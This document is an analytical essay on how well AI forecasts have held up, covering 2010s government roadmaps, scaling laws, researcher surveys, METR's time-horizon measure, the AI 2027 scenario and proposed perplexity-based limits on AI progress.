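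DARPA, JASON, China's industry ministry and the AAAI all treated labelled data as the main limit on machine learning, which was true of the image classifiers they had in mind. JASON also described a network that learns without labels by predicting the next word, and China's State Council listed learning without labels as a research problem, but neither made this approach the centre of a plan.

The belief that abilities would arrive sector by sector was strongest in government. China's ministry set an accuracy target for each product, and Japan's communications ministry expected a separate system for each problem. McKinsey gave each capability its own date. Facebook and OpenAI rejected the idea from the start. The belief does describe adoption fairly well, because hospitals and banks have different records, rules and reasons for caution. A ministry that mostly sees AI when somebody installs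 it could easily assume that abilities are invented in the order they are adopted.

Matsuo gave the fullest argument that perception and action must come before language, and the US research community also put robots ahead of conversation. Facebook's team expected language first, and Gartner gave conversation an earlier date than general AI. The assumption held for perception, since machines could label photographs well by 2015, but it was wrong to combine seeing and moving into one step.

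JASON was the only group to calculate how much compute a network would need for training, and it assumed the practical limit was two weeks on 16 chips. The others mostly omitted the subject. China's industry ministry, for instance, set a target speed for a training chip but didn't say how many chips one model might use.

Forecasters disagreed most about who would lead AI development. The White House research plan and the US research community expected general AI to depend on public money and universities, while the main White House report and JASON expected large private organisations to lead. Matsuo and the American analysts of China's plan also expected companies to lead. The forecasts favouring companies were mostly judgements about money, and were much more accurate than the same people's judgements about technique.

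### Why predicting text broke so many of them

Most of these failures stem from one training method, in which a language model learns without labels by predicting the next word fragment of ordinary text.

The models' breadth comes from the variety of their training text. A model may have to continue a recipe, a court judgment, a page of computer code, or a French sentence followed by its English translation. It will predict each one better if it has learned something about cooking, law, programming and French. A single training target therefore rewards thousands of skills at once, which is why the abilities arrived together. Robots had no comparable supply of data, so language abilities came before skilled movement.

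The remaining question for a company was how much a larger model would improve. Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, L. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law:

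L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula holds when there is enough data and the engineers choose the best model size for that amount of compute. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of parameters, and doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%.

A model with a loss of 2.30 typically gives the right fragment a probability of e^(−2.30), or about 10%.

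| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10× | 2.05 | 13% |
| 100× | 1.83 | 16% |
| 1,000× | 1.63 | 20% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

The returns from adding compute look very poor, but they were predictable, which few research projects costing millions of dollars can match. The scaling law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a laboratory could train a series of small models, extrapolate from their results, and know roughly what loss a much larger model would reach before paying to train it.

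Small improvements in loss can also bring large improvements in ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models could do, and soon afterward arithmetic improved suddenly at GPT-3's full size. The law could not have predicted this because it forecast only the loss. The team wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better results on useful tasks.

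Some details did not hold. The team expected the law to fail by about 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought that point was far away. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute within months, and GPT-4 later used more than twenty times as much. The team had also advised using most of any extra compute for a bigger model, so that ten times the compute would train a model five times as large on only twice the data. In 2022 DeepMind found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, and showed it with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat one four times its size trained with the same compute.

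### What a planner could have known

Kaplan's paper appeared in January 2020, five months after the last of the roadmaps. Earlier evidence existed, but it was less clear.

In December 2017, Baidu researchers published the first large study of how error falls as training data grows. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to train translation, language, image and speech models on increasing shares of their data. In all four fields, error fell as a power law. Better designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper, which was evidence against waiting for a new kind of system. In the same month, China's industry ministry published separate accuracy targets for each product.

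However, a planner who used the Baidu results to pick the field that gained most from extra data would have backed images over language. Ten times as much data cut an image classifier's loss by about 55%, but a word-predicting model's by only 14%. The supply of free text favoured language, but Hestness and colleagues did not compare how much data each field could still collect.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. The compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months. Faster chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a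 year on hardware, so OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would soon stop.

That directly challenged JASON's limit of two weeks on 16 chips. The same analysis also shows why the limit had seemed reasonable. It lists the transformer paper among important results that needed little compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. JASON's 16 chips, running at full speed, could have done that in about 13 hours. The limit allowed enough compute to invent the transformer, but far too little to find out what it could do.

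Richard Sutton made the general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He wrote that researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge would be the best way to improve a system. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use it overtake the handcrafted ones. He took his examples from chess, Go, vision and speech. In speech, he cited a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s in which statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

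The history in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" was a good reason to doubt a plan built on causal models and stores of facts, but it gave no reason to train on text, and Sutton did not mention language models. He wanted machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on the written record seems closer to the kind he warned against.

The case for scale and GPT-2's results were both public before the US research community finished its roadmap in August 2019. People writing roadmaps in 2015–2017 had much less evidence. They could not have known that text prediction would work, but they could have predicted that existing methods would fail without stating it as fact.

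### The case against extrapolating in 2018

Some people had good reasons to doubt the trend. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI itself wrote that costs would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. The Baidu team expected every curve to flatten once only irreducible error was left, such as mislabelled examples.

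Carey was right that the pace could not last. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to train, and GPT-3, two and a half years later, took about twice as many. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have taken about 500 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Growth did continue, but more slowly. Grok 4 came less than 13 years after AlexNet and took roughly a billion times as many operations, which is one doubling about every five months. A forecaster who expected training runs to stay affordable for a university department would have been badly wrong.

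Uncertainty about how to use the compute was a bigger problem than uncertainty about the trend. The largest run on OpenAI's chart was for a program that played Go, and in 2018 it would have been reasonable to conclude that scale worked best in games. OpenAI spent heavily on Dota 2, but the resulting system excelled only at that game, because scale produced broad ability only when the training data was broad.

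### What surveys of researchers expected

Surveys can show whether other researchers made the same errors as the roadmaps' writers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that Katja Grace's team repeated the survey with about 740 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

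| Survey | Even odds that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The questions behind the two columns are nearly the same, yet the answers differ by at least about 70 years. People asked to name a year also gave earlier dates than those asked to give a probability for a fixed year. Respondents evidently did not have a settled date in mind.

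The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave more useful answers about specific tasks. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024 and write a good school history essay by 2026. That is much closer to what happened than McKinsey's estimate from the same period that machines would reach human-level language understanding in 2055.

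In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 tasks. He found that the 2016 group had been too early on six and too late on six, and badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which machines still could not play as well as people. The 2022 group did far worse. Machines had achieved nine of the tasks by the time he wrote.

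All nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 survey group had expected, and eight fell outside its 90% range. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, though the group had expected them to take between four and ten years. The group also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had beaten champions in 2019.

Alexander suggests that respondents, whenever they are asked, choose a number of years that sounds right, such as five to ten for a task of medium difficulty. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky. His praise also depends on the method used to summarise the answers, since his table gives 2023 for the school essay and the published paper gives 2026.

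The researchers shared some of the roadmaps' assumptions about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, four years before AI could write a school essay. They expected AI to prove publishable mathematical theorems in about 2059. In 2023 they still expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three years later, in September 2026, as Williams reported, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

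### A set of forecasts that somebody graded

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It gives itself three hits, one partial hit and four misses for 2018, and four hits, one partial hit and one miss for 2019. The forecasters grade their own predictions, but they publish a reason for each grade.

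The 2019 State of AI Report, published the same year as the US research community's roadmap, predicted that start-ups using the recent advances in language processing would raise more than $100 million within a year, and that self-driving would remain largely at the research stage. The report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, counts both as hits. Both went against Matsuo's order of abilities. The short horizon made these predictions much easier, because the writers only had to notice what had just begun to work. None of the report's eight predictions from 2018 was about language models.

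In 2018 the report predicted that within a year access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The prediction missed its deadline, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

### What held

DARPA and JASON both said that neural networks would be unreliable in individual cases, and this remains true of far more capable systems. In 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the best models matched or beat people on doctoral-level science questions but were still poor at telling the time. Agents still failed 22.7% of the tasks in one test of real-world computer work, down from 80% a year earlier.

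The scaling laws help explain the persistence of Launchbury's criticism that these systems are statistically impressive but individually unreliable. They describe the loss, which is an average over billions of predictions. Training lowers that average without guaranteeing that any single answer is correct, so his description fits a model trained this way at any size.

AI models are opaque for a similar reason. Engineers choose the training target and the size of the network, but the abilities come from the training text, so nobody has a design document to consult when a model does something odd. Only 20% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and it is too early to score that forecast.

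JASON and the US research community were also right that advanced research was moving to organisations with a lot of money. If each 11% cut in the loss takes ten times as much compute, only a few organisations can afford the next cut. This law, which made JASON's compute estimate obsolete, also helped make its forecast about large organisations correct.

### Rival explanations

A cynic might say that the roadmaps were meant to win money, not to make serious predictions, and there is some evidence for this. DARPA (2018) presented the three waves alongside the $2 billion AI Next campaign, and DARPA (2019) gave the same history to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which authorises defence spending. An agency that wants to fund the next technology has a reason to emphasise the faults of the present one.

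But Prabhakar was presenting the waves two years before AI Next, and people with no budget to defend made similar mistakes. Respondents to the 2016 survey answered confidentially and still predicted that machines would fold laundry before they could write essays. McKinsey had no research programme to protect, and its predicted date for language was the latest of all. Budgets probably had more influence on which faults a document stressed than on what its writers believed.

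Committee authorship is another possible cause, and it explains the loss of uncertainty quite well, since committees tend to publish what all their members can accept. Experts in the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years. A few months later, the National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus of "at least decades" in its main text and put the wide range of expert opinion in a footnote. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worries about powerful AI, welcomed the report in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had recommended research on longer-term risks.

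Averaging does not explain the errors about technique, though. Matsuo wrote alone and Facebook's roadmap had three authors, and both got the technique wrong. The survey averaged its respondents' answers, and its dates for language were better than those in most roadmaps. The difference may be that its respondents answered separately, whereas the advisers to JASON and the White House had briefed and quoted one another.

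The most serious objection to these verdicts is that they rely on hindsight. Companies spent billions of dollars on predicting text and comparatively little on causal models or hybrids, so nobody knows what those methods would have achieved with the same money. Progress also depended on more than computing power. In 2023, researchers estimated how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been if any one of five inputs had been halved. They judged that cheaper computing mattered most, but that data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort all mattered substantially.

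This objection applies to only some of the claims. The claim that causal models would lead to general abilities is untested, and it would be unfair to mark it wrong because companies tried something else first. But a single counterexample refutes the claim that machines cannot converse or adapt without causal models, and GPT-3 was one, however well other approaches might have worked. Launchbury, Matsuo and the US research community all made claims of this second kind, and the "wrong" verdicts in the route column are based on those.

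## Current frameworks put to the same test

People who track or forecast AI today seldom claim, as Launchbury and Matsuo did, that machines must master one ability before they can gain another. They publish scales of ability, trends in test results, and dated scenarios. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a single number to decide how fast the leading companies may go. These frameworks can still repeat the failures of the 2010s if they assume that abilities arrive in a fixed order, depend on one technical route, or use a measure that stops working once systems get good at it. Some are worded so that no result could contradict them.

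### Scales of ability

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, published *Levels of AGI* in November 2023. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is another name for general AI. The team rated systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they cover. It defined five levels of performance:

- emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
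- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert: at least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults
- virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%
- superhuman: better than everyone

Each level has a narrow version, for one kind of task, and a general version, for a wide range of mental work that includes learning new skills. The team rated AlphaGo a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT an emerging general system.

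In 2016, the White House's advisers had no category for something like GPT-3, but "Levels of AGI" has one. It rates only what a system can do, not how it works, so a new technique would not upset its scale as language models upset DARPA's waves. It does not fix the order in which skills arrive, but it warns that the order could matter for safety, for instance if a system learned a lot of chemistry before it could reason well about ethics.

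The scale is hard to apply above the first general level. A competent general system has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks, but the team did not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Two fair readers could disagree about whether today's models, which are strong at proofs and weak at judgment, are competent. The scale is useful for wording forecasts, but it has no dates and so is not itself a forecast.

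OpenAI's scale is closer to a wave model. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A reasoner solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. An agent can spend several days acting for a user, an innovator helps with inventions, and the last level is AI that does the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI thought it was at the first level and close to the second.

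This order has held up much better than DARPA's. OpenAI released o1 two months after the report, its research agent in February 2025, and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But OpenAI was describing systems it meant to build, and it must already have been working on o1, so the list was partly a plan. The levels are also loosely worded. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was helping scientists before ChatGPT existed, and it could neither converse nor act for a user. A fixed order can at least be tested, if someone decides in advance what counts as reaching each level.

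The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine separate scales instead of a single one. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (June 2025) presents the scales, which more than 50 experts helped to develop. They cover language, social interaction, problem-solving, creativity, critical thinking, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and robotics. Each has five levels, and the fifth matches human ability. The AI of late 2024 reached level 3 in language, level 2 in problem-solving, and no higher than level 3 on any scale.

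Having nine separate scales avoids the need to decide whether language comes before robotics. But each scale still has a fixed order, so a system that meets a description at level 4 but fails one at level 2 has no proper place on it. The ratings were also slow to appear, and by June 2025 the problem-solving rating was already out of date because companies had released several strong reasoning models. The scales also can't measure much beyond human ability, which some systems have exceeded in parts of mathematics.

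### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon has become the usual starting point for forecasts that extend a measured trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and an estimate takes four steps:

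1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. It runs the AI agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

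The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two figures give a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so this is only an illustration. It does give some idea of how much unreliability a 50% measure leaves out.

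To forecast with the trend, a forecaster assumes that the horizon doubles every d months. After m months a horizon of H₀ becomes

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. The table shows what that horizon would be a year later under three doubling times. The seven-month doubling time is METR's first estimate of the long-run trend, and the other two are later estimates for recent models.

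| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. That fits the faster trends and rules out the slowest. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She extended the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little because recent progress looked faster. A working week is close to her 80th percentile. By March she thought the figure would pass 100 hours, which now looks too high, though the year is not quite over.

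She published both the forecast and the revision, with reasons, which no roadmap of the 2010s did. She revised the forecast because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The test was close to saturation, which had already happened to SWAG, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded by adding much longer tasks for the measurements that Kinniment and colleagues published in November.

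Two analyses suggest that METR's time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%.

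Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may reflect the choice of tasks. A forum essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, extends the point to every benchmark, arguing that scores can rank systems but cannot show how much better one is than another.

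The other weakness is breadth, because a horizon for software tasks cannot be transferred to work in a hospital or a law firm. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. Agents also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is the nearest modern equivalent of a roadmap with dates. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain's AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and better than any human AI researcher by August, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

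The scenario depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. It also draws on METR's time-horizon trend and assumes the doublings will get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite on a definite date, which never happens with a constant doubling time.

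*AI 2027* does fix an order, from programming to AI research to everything else, but it gives dates and figures that can be proved wrong. Readers began checking them within months. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenters noted that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had recently reached 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%.

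The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, graded its predictions in early 2026. Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the descriptions of how people would use AI were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the scenario's superhuman programmer in March 2027 would become 35, moving the milestone to about March 2028. The team moved its own forecast dates later at the end of 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

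Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was much harsher in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculated that the scenario's horizon at 80% success was more than 110 times as long as the task lengths OpenAI and Google reported from work inside their own companies. The gap had been widening since June. This is a poor test of the scenario's horizon, which was extrapolated from METR's tidy tasks, because Naam compared it with messy daily work. It is a better test of the scenario's inference that a system with such scores could take over the work of an AI laboratory.

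The scenario's forecast that AI would make OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026 has more support. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic points in the same direction, though it measured a different quantity. The main claims about 2027 cannot be checked yet.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal is a rule for companies, not a forecast, but it rests on a claim about how to measure AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a program to predict a very large body of data, and proposed that companies compare models by how well they predict.

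Perplexity is the usual score for this, and it follows directly from the loss L, the average of −ln p in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The loss also measures compression, since a good predictor can store text in fewer bits. At a loss of 2.30, the average fragment takes 2.30 / ln 2, or about 3.3 bits.

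Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extrapolating the 2022–2025 trend would have badly underestimated the 2026 models.

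On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on the idea by proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Without those details, nobody can yet judge whether a company has kept to the proposal.

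The claim that perplexity tracks ability has proved only partly true. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining and does not capture the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the ability of the best models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

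Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, good for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because they learn to solve scientific problems and write code during reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

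The AI Futures Project had reached similar conclusions two days earlier. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could game a cap by training a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass under any cap. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. A cap would also let companies store up better training methods and use them all at once when the cap rose. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because some delay is better than none and companies could improve the rule later.

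A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which weakens as companies get more out of the same computers. A METR researcher makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a perplexity limit repeats an error of the 2010s by tying policy to one technical route. Pachocki acknowledged this problem, and also that companies are hard to compare, that perplexity isn't linked to practical tests of danger, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

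### Which frameworks could be wrong

| Framework | Dates | Order of abilities | Technical route | Could the measure run out? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | None | Open | Open | Only at superhuman level | Nothing, because it is a set of definitions |
| OpenAI's five levels | None | Fixed | Open | It has no measure | A later level arriving first |
| OECD indicators | None | Fixed within each scale | Open | Yes, at human level | Nothing beyond a disputed rating |
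| METR's time horizons | From the trend | Open | Open | Yes, so METR adds longer tasks | A long period without a doubling |
| *AI 2027* | Month by month | Fixed | Scaling, then AI doing AI research | Yes, where it uses METR's measure | Its dates passing without the events |
| Perplexity limits | None | Open | Pretraining | Yes, at an unknown floor | Much stronger models with the same perplexity |

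All six frameworks allow for one system doing many kinds of work, which most roadmaps of the 2010s did not, though this improvement was easy to make after 2022. Only *AI 2027* makes a definite claim about who will build these systems, placing a single American company in the lead and a Chinese rival behind it.

Some forecasters now give dates and figures and report their own errors, which is a harder-won improvement. METR and *AI 2027* do this best. The scales of ability are no easier to prove wrong than DARPA's third wave was, but a scale that only describes the present does less harm than an undated prediction, because nobody has to spend money based on it.

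### How forecasts since 2021 have fared

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on four tests for June 2022. His review, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), found that their largest miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, where they expected 12.7% and the best model got 50.3%. They also underestimated the score on a general knowledge test, predicting 57.1% when the best model got 67.5%, but were close on two tests of image and video recognition.

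The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias over a longer period. In 2022 it ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier tournaments. It published a review in 2025, when some of the outcomes were known. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
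|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and general forecasting skill evidently did not make up for failing to notice how fast language models were improving.

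The people who answered the survey about 2025 did much better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Question | Level known at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
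| OSWorld: simple computer work | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were 20 points too low. Some forecasters assumed the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from the trend in its scores, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were seven points too high, perhaps because forecasters expected companies to concentrate on a popular test. All these questions were easier than the tournament's because they looked only one year ahead. The respondents were also mostly people who already followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to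 outperform people at every task by 2030.

Forecasters who expected general AI soon and those who expected it later predicted benchmark results about equally well, so accuracy on these predictions does not show whose long-range forecast to believe.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the seven in money terms. Its starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. The public also worried far less than the respondents had expected. People who are good at predicting AI test scores may not be good at predicting AI's effects, which McKinsey and PwC also had the most trouble predicting.

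### Practices that follow from the failures

The cases suggest some specific habits for anyone writing a roadmap now.

1. Give each stage a date and a probability. DARPA's third wave had neither, so its defenders can always call it late. Cotra's percentiles show exactly how far off she was.
2. Define the measure before anyone knows the result. China's targets for its AI industry left open what to count, and the AI Plus plan of 2025 has the same gap.
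3. Plan to replace each test before systems master it. DARPA set a four-year target for common sense on a test that BERT had already beaten. METR's longer tasks are a good model to follow.
4. Ask what a single new method would do to every date at once. McKinsey gave each ability its own year and then had to move eight of them together.
5. Keep more than one technical route in view, and measure the finished system as well as its parts. JASON studied training runs that fitted on 16 chips, and a cap on perplexity alone would overlook reinforcement learning.
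6. Forecast use separately from ability. Driverless cars came later than Japan's planners expected partly because of law, cost and safety testing, and AI revenue in 2025 grew faster than forecasters of test scores foresaw.
7. Keep old forecasts next to the new ones and explain the change. Gartner's chart lost entries without showing why. DARPA's plan to revise the AI Forge problems every six months will be more useful if it keeps the old lists.
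8. Record what arrived without a forecast. Kott and Perconti's method left out such surprises.
9. Collect forecasts separately before the forecasters talk. The agreement between JASON and the White House was weak evidence because they shared advisers.

### The opposite mistake

The roadmaps of the 2010s mostly failed by underestimating what scale would do. A forecaster who learns only that lesson may now assume that scaling must continue. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

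There is also a reason to expect the fast trend to slow. A company that spends a small share of its computing power on reinforcement learning can multiply that share quickly, but once the share is large, further growth depends on buying more computers. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about METR's figures from early 2026, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's November measurements do not yet show a slowdown.

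A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a working week, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-year horizon in about July 2028. At the older rate of seven months, they would reach it in early 2030, and if money or useful training tasks run short, it might take much longer. A planner who uses METR's trend should give a probability for each of these outcomes, because the trend can't be used to predict when it will end.
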